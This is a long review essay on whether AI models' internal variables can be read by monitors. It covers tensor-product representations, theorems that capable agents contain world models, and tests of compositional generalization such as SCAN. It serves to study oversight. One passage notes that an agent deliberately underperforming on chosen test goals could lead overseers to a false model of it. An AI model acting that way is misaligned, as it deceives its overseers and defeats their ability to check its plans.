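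A probe for a filler can go wrong more easily. One trained only on sentences in which John is the agent could miss him completely when he is the patient, because the patterns for John as agent, (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), and John as patient, (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0), are perpendicular. Fodor and Pylyshyn had raised a similar worry about networks in which "John-agent" and "John-patient" are basic features. They wrote that such features are no more closely related to each other than to "has-a-handle". In Smolensky's scheme the two patterns are related, because the same John vector goes into both, but a monitor can find the relation only if it is given the roles or labelled examples of each. A monitor trained only on thieves in corridors could likewise miss a thief in a vault.

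Capacity is also limited, because at most two role vectors can be perpendicular when each consists of two numbers. If a third role had the vector (1, 0), multiplying by the agent vector would return John plus 0.71 times whoever filled the third role. Smolensky shows that the components can be recovered perfectly when the structure is within the network's capacity, and that accuracy declines gradually beyond it. If a network packed many roles into few dimensions, even an overseer with the right role vectors would therefore get readings that mix fillers together.

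### Can parts that are not there cause anything?

Van Gelder, in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, distinguishes two kinds of compositionality, one essential to Classical systems and the other typical of connectionist ones. A representation is *concatenatively* compositional if it contains its parts, as the written sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "John". It is *functionally* compositional if general, reliable procedures can build the whole from its parts and recover them, whether or not the whole contains them. Smolensky's matrices are functionally compositional. A multiplication recovers the vector (1, 0) from the matrix for "John loves Mary", although the vector appears nowhere in that matrix.

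Functional compositionality guarantees that some procedure recovers the parts, but the procedure need not be simple. Suppose John has the number 1 and Mary the number 2, and a system stores "a loves b" as the single number 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ. Then "John loves Mary" is 2 × 9 = 18 and "Mary loves John" is 4 × 3 = 12. Factorizing the number always recovers both people. But the four possible sentences have the codes 6, 12, 18 and 36, and their agents are John, Mary, John and Mary, so no linear probe can separate the agents with a threshold. A simple monitor that relies on such a probe therefore can't reliably identify the agent, even though the stored number fully determines it.

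Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, rejected Smolensky's solution. They stipulated that one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if it is physically present whenever the other is. They argued that the John vector isn't present when the network holds the matrix, so it can't cause anything and processing can't be sensitive to it. In their view, only the activities of the units have causal effects.

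Interventions can test part of this objection. Subtracting John ⊗ agent from the matrix for "John loves Mary" and adding Mary ⊗ agent gives the matrix for "Mary loves Mary". If the later layers find the agent by multiplying the matrix by the agent vector, their answer will change from John to Mary. Fodor and McLaughlin could still reply that the units caused the change and the John vector is only a way of describing them. That reply may matter for a theory of the mind, but a monitor needs only a description that predicts what happens when someone changes the state.

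Their other objection, which bears more directly on monitoring, is that a vector has no unique breakdown into components. The matrix for "John loves Mary" is also the sum of John plus Mary in the role (1, 0) and John minus Mary in the role (0, 1), both scaled by 0.71. The four numbers alone give no reason to choose agent and patient over these alternative roles. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, answers that a Classical machine has the same problem, because something has to make it split "Jack loves Jill" at the spaces and not into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". In both cases, Guarini argues, the wiring of the rest of the system determines the right division. If Guarini is right, overseers can't identify the variables from the latent state alone. They also have to find out which directions later computations use.

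Fodor and McLaughlin also complained that connectionism permits systematicity without requiring it. Smolensky could wire a network so that it can represent "John loves Mary" only if it can represent "Mary loves John", but he could just as well wire one that can represent "John loves Mary" only if it can represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. Guarini replies that tensor-product networks are not neutral between these options, since any network with the filler and role vectors can form all the combinations. The complaint still has some force for trained networks in general. A transformer's design doesn't require its role vectors to stay the same across contexts, so whether they do depends on training.

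Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, thinks that both sides misunderstand their disagreement. The Classical view requires representations with a combinatorial structure and processes that respond to it. Whether the parts sit side by side, as on a tape, is a question about implementation. Aydede concludes that if Smolensky's networks work as Smolensky hopes, they have a language of thought. Smolensky wanted his networks to do more than implement symbolic rules, because he expected a network that did only that to be as brittle as the symbolic programs it copied. He wanted networks that satisfy many soft constraints at once, with symbols as a useful description of the information they process. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, was still arguing that Smolensky's solution failed.

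### From systematic behaviour to readable parts

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, point out that correct performance on rearranged inputs (behavioural systematicity) does not establish an internal structure that reuses the same parts (representational systematicity). Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about representations, but most tests that cite them measure behaviour. An AI developer who borrowed their reasoning to defend a monitor would therefore need more than correct behaviour on new combinations to show that the model represents their parts and that the monitor can read them.

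A thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans shows that the same behavior can come from different internal representations. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes his toy language of ten names and ten predicates, which together make 100 sentences. One speaker knows 20 rules, one for each word, and another knows 100 separate rules, one for each sentence. Both handle all 100 sentences identically, although the first has something like a factored representation and the second a joint one. Evans proposed to tell them apart by teaching each speaker a new name in one sentence, then checking whether they understand it with the other nine predicates. Only the speaker with rules for words has any basis for understanding those new sentences.

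The developer's inference therefore needs a test that only a system with the right competence can pass. Vegner and colleagues give an example from animal psychology. To test whether animals grasped the relation "same", researchers showed them a pair of identical shapes and asked them to choose another identical pair. Some of the animals turned out to be responding to how much a set of items varied. Similarly, a network might pass a test of new combinations because each word had already appeared in training in every position where the test put it. Vegner and colleagues take a stricter standard from the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley, *strong* systematicity, which requires success with words in grammatical positions they never occupied in training. They doubt that anyone can establish this for large pretrained models, because outsiders don't know what those models were trained on.

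Even a perfect test of systematic behaviour would show that a model has systematic representations only if nothing else can produce that behaviour. Fodor and Pylyshyn claim that nothing else can, largely on the grounds that they saw no other explanation. Vegner and colleagues say that a model that behaved systematically without such representations would be a major theoretical breakthrough, but that researchers would have to look inside a model to identify one. Some recent work tries to prove a version of Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim mathematically.

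Even if a model has systematic representations, the overseer still needs a simple function that recovers their parts and stays the same wherever the monitor will run. The people in the number 18, for example, can't be recovered so simply. The overseer also needs enough labels to find the function. The parts must be familiar to people and, if the monitor is meant to predict behaviour, the model must use them. Systematic behaviour doesn't establish any of these conditions.

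A model's failure on new combinations doesn't show that a monitor reading its variables would fail, either. Young children who know that hidden objects still exist sometimes fail tests of that knowledge because they are distracted. Vegner and colleagues describe a similar case in a transformer trained on problems that combined several hidden variables. It failed on problems unlike those in its training, even though the experimenters could decode the variables from its activity. It succeeded once they added a second network that took the decoded variables as input.

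### Where the dispute stands

Large language models have revived the argument. Russin and colleagues conclude that modern networks have plausibly overcome the charge that they can't reproduce compositional behaviour. They credit both network design and metalearning, in which a network trains on many tasks and learns how to pick up new ones. But a network that succeeds may still do so by implementing a symbol system, which is the other half of the dilemma. Vegner and colleagues are more cautious, finding mixed evidence of systematic representations in transformers and many cases where the models rely on shortcuts instead.

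Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how hard it is to agree even on whether a model's behaviour is systematic. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small artificial languages, and it matched people's accuracy on new instructions and made some of the same mistakes. Critics replied that it failed on slight variations, such as more repetitions of an action than its training included. These failures count against the model if the standard is an ideal symbol system, which would never make them, but less clearly if the standard is people, who aren't perfectly systematic either.

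Evidence about internal mechanisms matters more for overseers. Millière and Buckner report that transformers trained on artificial programs learned to track which value belongs to which variable, using their vector space as a kind of addressable memory. Some language models link attributes to the right entities by adding a shared marker vector to both, similar to Smolensky's role vectors. Millière and Buckner conclude that transformers can learn systematic computations over vectors with hidden compositional structure, but they consider it an open question whether this makes transformers Classical systems with a language of thought.

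Others think the question no longer needs an answer. *The Systematicity Challenge, Symbols, and Emergence in Connectionist Networks* describes this position, eliminative connectionism, as having the most implicit support in current AI. On this view, a network that behaves intelligently is intelligent, whether or not anyone can find symbols inside it. The essay says the field has no consensus, and suggests that much of the work on network internals reflects a wish to find symbols there.

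If the eliminativists are right, the growing abilities of AI systems give no reason to expect readable variables. If a capable model implements a symbol system, its overseers can at least expect recurring parts, though they may have to track those parts from place to place. Under Aydede's broader definition, overseers can expect less, because a system can have a language of thought and still store its parts in a form that no simple probe can read.

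## Must a capable agent have a world model, and must that model be divided into variables?

Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred how people's minds must store thoughts from what people can think. A recent series of theorems similarly implies that an AI agent that succeeds at enough different tasks must contain a model of its surroundings. Researchers had long disagreed about this. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses. Richens, Abel and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a proof in *General agents contain world models* (2025).

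### Questioning an agent about its world

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with some probability P. These probabilities never change, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent always sees which state it is in. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on their error.

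A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, through a series of actions that all have to work, or find an engineer. An agent has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. The theorem assumes the agent doesn't choose at random, but makes no assumptions about its design or training.

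If the robot looks for an engineer, this suggests that the repair is unlikely to work. The proof turns such choices into measurements. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button starts a pump. We give the agent a goal that involves ten presses, and its first action commits it to one of two outcomes: at most r presses start the pump, or more than r do. The agent can't change the odds of a press, so it does best by committing to the likelier outcome. If each press works half the time, the choices look like this:

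| r | At most r presses work | More than r presses work | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 83% | more than r |
| 4 | 38% | 62% | more than r |
| 5 | 62% | 38% | at most r |
| 6 | 83% | 17% | at most r |

An optimal agent switches at r = 5. Someone who didn't know the probability could infer from the switch that it lies between about 0.45 and 0.55. An agent with a positive failure rate may pick the worse option when the two are nearly as likely, which blurs the switching point. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ still satisfies

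|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/8.1) ≈ 0.25 at n = 10 and √(0.5/89.1) ≈ 0.07 at n = 100. For any δ below 1, this limit approaches zero as n grows, so even an agent with a high failure rate needs an accurate model if it maintains that rate on very long tasks.

The guarantee is weakest for rare events, including the rare failures that overseers care a great deal about. If a valve sticks once in a hundred times, the same agent at depth 100 may be wrong about that probability by up to 0.015, which is more than the probability itself (0.01). It could treat the valve as if it never sticks and still meet the theorem's standard of competence.

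Agents that care only about the next step need no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal for every goal that its first action must achieve immediately, we cannot infer a useful limit on any transition probability from its choices. An agent that must open a valve at once by pressing one of two buttons needs to know which button is more likely to work, but not whether that button works 90% or 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues also point out a weakness in a well-known 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which is often summarized as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem's conditions allow a regulator that takes the same action in every state.

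Real agents don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions exactly. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, all the trained agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### How much of the world does the model cover?

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that complete failures of this kind are hard to avoid for agents whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal. If such an agent is imperfect, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some depth at which it fails more often than that on some goal. So no imperfect agent of this type can reach the limit in which the recovered model becomes exact.

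They test one transition at a time instead of requiring competence everywhere. Where an agent passes, the limit on the error is tighter unless n is very large. In the pump example, the limit falls from 0.25 to 0.09 at depth 10 and from 0.07 to 0.04 at depth 100. In a 625-state maze, they placed a key and a door where the agent had passed the test, and it reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper where it had failed, it often got stuck in loops.

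The test compares the agent's choices with the true probability, so whoever runs it must already have a good estimate of that probability from a simulator or recorded data. It can confirm that an agent knows something its overseers also know, but in the diamond vault, overseers need the facts they don't know. Lu and colleagues also prove that where an agent performs poorly, a wrong model of the world can explain its behaviour as well as the true one, so overseers can't tell from behaviour alone which facts the agent has wrong.

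Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* for agents that follow instructions in ordinary language. Such agents must have a partial world model that covers the states and actions relevant to what they can achieve. For example, a robot arm needs to predict what will happen when it grips a block within reach, but it doesn't need to predict this for a block across the room.

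Richens and colleagues hope that overseers will use recovered models to check the plans of systems they can't otherwise interpret. Scale is one obstacle, because the procedure estimates transition probabilities one by one, and a plant with twenty two-valued variables has about a million states and therefore about a trillion such probabilities for each action. The method also assumes that the agent pursues every test goal competently, so an agent that deliberately performed badly on selected goals could lead its overseers to a false model.

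### What must an agent remember?

All these results assume that the agent sees the true state. But an overseer of a real plant mostly wants to know about things the sensors don't show, and the agent has to infer those parts of the current state. Two extensions of the theorem cover this case, and they differ in what they require the agent to know.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, since an agent allowed to fail half the time could settle every either-or choice by tossing a coin. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for non-random agents. The result then carries over to agents that can't see the state, even if every state looks the same to them.

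This is possible because the goals have no deadline. After its first choice, the agent can move at random, and sooner or later it will have pressed the pump's button often enough, whether or not it can tell that it has. Only the first choice requires knowledge, and all the agent needs to know is the odds. Cifuentes notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has, and that if the goals referred to observations rather than true states, an optimal agent might not need to know the odds either. So an agent can have a world model in this sense, including an accurate probability that a press starts the pump, without knowing whether the pump is running. Its overseers could learn the plant's general rules from that model, but not the plant's current state.

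Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, does derive a requirement on what the agent keeps track of. Each test consists of a fixed series of actions and an event that may show up in the observations that follow. The agent bets on whether the event will happen. Its regret is the fraction by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible chance. If w is the probability that it makes the worse bet, and the event's probability differs from 50% by m, then

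regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

The assumption is weaker than Richens and colleagues' because the agent's regret only has to be low on average over many tests, so it may fail badly on a few. The agent may also randomize its choices.

Suppose an operator may have drained a tank an hour ago, and the sensors now show the same thing either way. If the agent opens the valve, water flows with probability 90% if the tank is full and 10% if the operator drained it. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories must bet on "water flows" with the same probability q in both. It then bets wrongly with probability 1 − q if the tank is full and q if it was drained, which averages to 1/2. Both chances of water flowing are m = 0.4 away from 50%, so a wrong bet has a regret of 4m/(1 + 2m) ≈ 0.89, and the average regret over the two cases is about 0.44, whatever q is. An agent with low average regret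 therefore can't have the same memory after both histories in many pairs that call for opposite, confident bets. To avoid this regret in the tank example, its memory must differ depending on whether the operator drained the tank.

Bets at even odds reveal only which side of 50% the agent favours, so probabilities of 60% and 90% look the same. Nayebi shows that overseers can estimate the agent's probability by offering it a choice between the bet and a lottery with known odds, and varying the lottery's odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that always picks the better option (zero regret), the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05.

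Nayebi then considers tests that fall into separate blocks, such as one about the valve and another about the tank. Low overall regret implies that, within each block, the agent's memory rarely merges histories that need different bets. Nayebi calls this *informational modularity*. The guarantee is weaker for blocks that are rarely tested. If only 1% of tests concern the alarm, the memory of an agent with an average regret of 0.001 could still wrongly merge the two histories in more than a fifth of the alarm tests with margins as wide as the tank's. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

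### The same behaviour from different layouts

Despite its name, informational modularity doesn't require a modular layout. In the plant example, the network with the joint code never merges two combinations of valve, alarm and tank, so it satisfies Nayebi's condition perfectly for valve, alarm and tank tests. But a probe trained on seven of the eight combinations misreads the tank in the remaining one.

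This applies to all the theorems above, because a procedure that uses only an agent's choices can't distinguish a factored representation from a joint one. If this network and its factored counterpart had output stages that always chose the same actions, they would answer every either-or question identically, and questioning either one would yield the same world model. Even a giant table listing the right action for every history and goal would yield that model, though Li and colleagues designed their definition of a world model to exclude lookup tables. Richens and colleagues prove that a capable agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities, but they say explicitly that this doesn't establish how the agent uses them. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovers the environment's rules from an agent's estimates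 of how well each action will turn out. These estimates are richer evidence than the choices alone, but either kind of representation could produce them.

One of Nayebi's results shows that two agents with vanishing regret on the same tests must end up with equivalent memories, provided that neither keeps more distinctions than confident betting requires. But the memories are equivalent only up to *invertible recoding*, meaning that some rule, however complicated, translates each agent's memory states into the other's without loss. Suppose agent A has one unit each for the valve, the alarm and the tank. Agent B has the same valve and alarm units, but its third unit is on when either the alarm is sounding or the tank is empty, but not both. Each memory determines the other, so both agents can place the same bets. A linear probe can read the tank's state from A but not from B, because recovering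 it from B requires the "exclusive or" function. Real networks probably also store details that their tasks don't need, in which case the theorem doesn't guarantee even this much agreement.

The recovered probabilities also don't always show how variables affect one another. If the tank's level and the alarm both change within one time step, the same table of transitions may fit a plant where a low level sets off the alarm and one where the alarm's circuit shuts off the inflow. Richens and colleagues and Nayebi both note that relations between simultaneous parts of the state generally can't be identified from the transitions. Nayebi adds that questions about what would have happened otherwise can also go unanswered. Suppose a pump starts half the time whether or not anyone presses the button. If it starts without a press, the probabilities don't determine whether it would also have started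 with one.

An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt does yield causal relations between variables, because it is about agents that adapt to changes in their environment rather than to new goals. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* gives the intuition. To keep control of an outcome when other things change, the agent must have learned what influences the outcome, then what influences those influences, and so on back through the whole causal diagram. But the theorem's set-up already includes the diagram and its variables, so the theorem doesn't show that a robust agent must divide the world into variables or store each one separately.

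These theorems support only the first of the five conditions for readable state. They show that the information must be present somewhere in the agent if its tasks depend on it. They don't show that a probe could decode it or that one variable is separate from the rest. They show that the agent's answers to the test questions depend on the information, but not that the agent relies on the same information in other tasks. The theorems also assume familiarity, because the questioner chooses the states or observations that the goals refer to.

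Questioning an agent has limits even when an overseer only wants to predict what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a world model guides the agent, and derive limits on how precisely its past behaviour can predict what it will do in a new environment. Overseers who need more precise predictions than this have to examine the agent's internals.

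### Why a divided model may still be likely

The strongest reason to expect separate variables is that no agent could learn the trillion-entry table one entry at a time. To handle a plant of that size, an agent must apply what it learns about the valve while the tank is full to times when the tank is empty. Representing the valve separately makes this easy and takes far fewer units than encoding whole combinations. An agent with limited capacity and experience should therefore tend towards a divided model.

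It is a good argument, but it assumes two things that the theorems about capable agents don't. The world must consist of parts that behave much the same way whatever the other parts are doing, and training must find and prefer the economical solution. Economy also doesn't determine which variables the agent will use. Agents A and B both need only three units, but A's rules for predicting the plant may be simpler, since B must revise its third unit whenever the alarm changes, even if the tank stays the same. That advantage favours variables that make prediction easy, which may or may not be the ones that people use.

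Some theorems state such premises explicitly. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) considers a network that uses one shared representation for infinitely many tasks, each of which depends on only some of the underlying variables. If training also limits each task's readout to no more parts of the representation than the task has relevant variables, then under certain technical assumptions the representation must represent the variables separately. This holds even if the variables are correlated, as an alarm and an empty tank would be.

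Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) do not need to assume sparsity in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*. The true situation is a point with D coordinates, such as the levels of D tanks. An agent receives noisy and distorted measurements of the point and answers many yes-or-no questions about it at once. Each question is whether the point lies on a given side of a straight boundary, for example whether the levels of two tanks add up to more than some amount. An optimal agent gives the correct probability for every answer, and that probability reveals how far its best estimate of the point is from the boundary. With at least D boundaries in independent directions, these distances determine the estimate's position. If the network produces each answer by passing its latent state through a standard S-shaped function, a linear probe can read the coordinates from that state.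 If there are many more random boundaries than coordinates, the directions that represent the coordinates in the latent state are also nearly perpendicular to one another.

The proof requires noise, because without it the probabilities would all be 0 or 1 and the distances could not be recovered from them. Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks and small transformers on such tasks, and both learned representations that let a readout work on situations outside its training data. This result is much closer to what a monitor needs than anything that follows from competence alone, because it makes the variables both decodable and separate. But it depends on which questions the agent has to answer. A question such as "Is exactly one of the two tanks empty?" has no single straight boundary, and Vafidis and colleagues leave open which sets of more complicated boundaries would still make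 the coordinates readable.

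## How well do trained models handle new combinations of familiar parts?

An AI trained to run a large plant will see only some of the plant's possible states during training, so it has to handle new combinations of familiar conditions. Researchers call this ability compositional generalization, and they usually test it by looking only at a model's behavior. They remove some combinations of a task's parts from the training data but keep every part in other combinations. The compositional generalization gap is the difference between the trained model's accuracy on the combinations it saw and its accuracy on the ones they removed.

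A model can do worse on new combinations because any limited set of examples fits many rules, and only some of those rules hold elsewhere. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, mentions image classifiers that were trained on horses photographed mostly in pastures and then had trouble recognizing a horse on anything but grass. More photographs of pastures would not have helped. Developers usually respond by enlarging the training data until the model rarely meets anything new, but Conklin points out that this reduces how much the model has to generalize. A high score may therefore mean that the model recombines parts well or that its training data left little to recombine. Telling which requires knowing what the data contained.

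### The SCAN commands

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), Lake and Baroni built SCAN, a test in which they controlled the data completely. A network has to translate commands into sequences of actions. For example, "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump, and "walk around left" becomes a left turn and a step, repeated four times. The grammar generates 20,910 commands from 13 words, and the outputs use 6 actions. They tested recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then the leading method for machine translation.

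When trained on a random 80% of the commands and tested on the rest, the best network got 99.8% right. Training on only 4% of the commands was enough for 93% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 54% with 2% of the commands and about 5% with 1%.

This result is weaker evidence of recombination than it looks, because SCAN has only 102 phrases of the type "jump around right twice". A command is either one phrase or two phrases joined by "and" or "after", which gives 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands. A random 4% of them contains each phrase about 16 times, so a network could memorize every phrase whole and learn only how to join two of them. Lake and Baroni noticed that even in the 2% sample, every phrase they looked for from the test commands had already occurred in training, eight times on average.

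Lake and Baroni therefore tried harder ways of dividing the data between training and testing. In one, the networks trained on all the commands that need up to 22 actions and were tested on commands that need 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right, and nearly all the successes they examined were on the shortest of the new sequences. When they gave the networks the correct length of each answer, the best score rose only to 60.2%.

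In another test, the word "jump" appeared in training only as a command by itself, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in every kind of phrase. The recurrent networks failed almost completely on phrases such as "jump twice", which a person who understands "walk twice" and has just learned "jump" can follow immediately.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. The "jump" test does have a weakness, because nothing in its training data shows that "jump" belongs with "walk" and "run". A network could fit that data perfectly by treating "jump" as a command that can never be modified. People expect "jump" to work like other verbs because they have spent years learning verbs, but the networks started with no experience of any language.

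### Practice at learning new words

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tested whether a network could acquire that expectation through practice. They trained a small transformer on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own artificial language. In every episode, the network received study examples and new instructions to carry out. The meanings of the words changed from one episode to the next, so memorizing them didn't help. The network had to work out the meanings from the examples and then combine them. Lake and Baroni call this method meta-learning for compositionality.

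People and the trained network were tested on the same invented language. "Dax" stands for a red circle, "wif" for a green one and "lug" for a blue one. "Blicket" alternates the items on either side of it, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps the items on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red. Someone who understands both words can work out that "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green.

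The 25 participants studied 14 examples and then answered ten new instructions. They got 80.7% right, and the network got 82.4%. On answers longer than any in the examples, people got 72.5% right and the network got 77.8%. The network's figures come from the most systematic of ten training runs. When that network always gave its most likely answer instead of sampling, it made no errors.

The network made some of the same mistakes as people, such as turning each word into exactly one circle, but Lake and Baroni had put mistakes of these kinds into the training answers at roughly the human rate. The shared mistakes therefore show that a transformer can learn people's habits along with the rules, but not that it would develop those habits by itself.

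They then applied the method to SCAN and to COGS, a test in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. These are the error rates for a transformer trained in the ordinary way and one trained with metalearning:

| Test | Ordinary training | Metalearning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN: "jump" in new phrases | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN: "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN: "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
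| COGS: new uses of words | 6.08% | 0.87% |

The metalearning network's error rate was 100% on SCAN's longer sequences and on three types of new sentence structure in COGS. Practice with changing word meanings had taught it to handle new words but not longer or more complex structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the practice episodes, even if its instructions are new.

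A separate experiment in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* supports their main finding. A network trained on many tasks could handle combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its study examples.

Critics who reran Lake and Baroni's published network in 2025 found that the practice episodes had covered most of what the test episodes required. If one ignores the names of the words, 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a set of three function rules that had occurred together in training. The critics also wrote new instructions for one of the languages and sampled ten answers to each. In another episode, the network kept treating the word for "twice" as "thrice", although the study examples showed otherwise. Some of its other errors followed no pattern. The critics consider these worse, since a misunderstood rule produces consistent mistakes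 that someone can find and correct. They also objected that the set-up limited instructions to about ten words and answers to eight symbols, too few to test longer structures. They concluded that no neural network has yet learned to combine parts as systematically as people do.

A rerun of one network with 1.4 million parameters can't support such a broad conclusion. The critics also want a successful system to make only systematic errors, yet more than half of the human participants' errors in the 2023 study fitted neither of the two patterns that Lake and Baroni identified. But the critique does narrow the original claim. An ordinary transformer with no built-in symbols can learn to use a new word in new phrases about as well as people do, if it has practised on similar rules. The study doesn't show that this skill extends to other kinds of rules.

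### Does scale close the gap?

Most AI developers rely on larger models and more data rather than on special practice. Early results for this approach were discouraging. *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) tested language models with up to 540 billion parameters on translating sentences into a formal language. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) reports that when the researchers retrained all of a model's weights for the task, larger models generally did no better on new combinations, or did worse. Larger models did improve when they learned the task from examples in the prompt, but smaller retrained models still outperformed them.

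Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that scale can be enough in a controlled setting. They built tasks from M modules, each of which is a table of weights Θ. A task selects up to K modules, multiplies each by a strength z, and adds them up to make a small network that turns an input x into an output y:

y = Ω · ReLU((z₁Θ₁ + … + z_KΘ_K) x).

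ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and Ω is a final set of weights that all tasks share. With 16 modules, there are 560 ways to choose three, even before their strengths vary. Redhardt and colleagues trained a second network to predict y from x and a description of the task. They trained it on some of the tasks and tested it on the others.

Ordinary networks trained on enough tasks could handle tasks they had not seen, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. When each task combined three of 16 modules, the networks' predictions accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs on new tasks. This held for all six ways of describing the task, which included naming the modules in a sentence and giving worked examples. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks.

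Redhardt and colleagues offer an explanation for why larger networks don't generalize worse, even though they have more room to memorize. Memorizing every task takes a network whose size grows exponentially with the number of modules in a task, but they prove that a network can closely approximate all the tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to M. As the number of combinations rises, the general solution therefore becomes far smaller than the memorized one. They don't prove that training will find this smaller solution, though other research suggests that training often favours simple solutions.

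Their positive result depends on what the training data covers. Every module has to appear, and the modules must not split into groups that never appear together. If modules A and B occur only with each other, and so do C and D, the data don't determine how A combines with C. Redhardt and colleagues prove that different families of tasks can agree on all such training data and disagree on the mixed tasks, so using a larger network doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Performance also fell noticeably when a few modules seldom occurred in training, but not when a few occurred especially often. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a network can memorize the handful of cases in which a rare module appears. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) likewise found that the variety of combinations matters more than the amount of data in vision models.

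A jammed sensor in a plant might be such a rare module. Ten million hours of records from normal operation could contain three examples of it, all with a full tank. Training on more records of the same kind would make the model better at predicting normal operation, but it still wouldn't learn what a jammed sensor does when the tank is empty.

Small networks can still fail badly when they have to chain familiar operations. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) trained a network on transformations of rows of coloured cells, with a label identifying each transformation. The network scored 93% on transformations from its training. On puzzles that combined them, it got about two-thirds of the symbols right but almost never produced a completely correct answer. The label helped with familiar transformations but hindered combinations, apparently because the network had learned to rely on it instead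 of on the examples it was given.

Some critics believe that scale will never be enough. Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini-high on English grammar. The model correctly analysed "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which means that dogs followed by other dogs also follow dogs. Murphy and colleagues then replaced "dog" with an invented word, "glart", and added an extra "glarts" that made the sentence ungrammatical. The model accepted it as grammatical. In another test, it rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences in a list of 16, but also three of the five grammatical ones. When asked for an ungrammatical sentence, it sometimes wrote a grammatical one.

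In the "glart" example, the model did fail to apply a familiar pattern to a new word. Other items are harder to interpret. The model rejected "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which is acceptable if Saul is, say, a pet that Jimmy could win as a prize, but many people might miss that reading too. The sample was also small, with three tries per prompt. Murphy and colleagues conclude that more computing power alone won't overcome this limitation, but they tested only one model at one setting, so their results can't show how performance changes with computing power.

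### Frontier models in late 2026

Newer models now score about as well as people on some tests designed to expose this kind of weakness. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many with trick wording. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%. Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 81.9%, and the test's makers have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model.

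Models with high average scores can still be unreliable. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. But when they had to answer every variant correctly on every try to pass a family, they passed an average of only 85.8% of the families. The best of them passed 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies that model as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

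Part of this drop is expected, because a model must get all sixteen answers in a family right, four tries at each of four variants. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would do this in 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of families. The best models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in a few families, and average accuracy doesn't show which.

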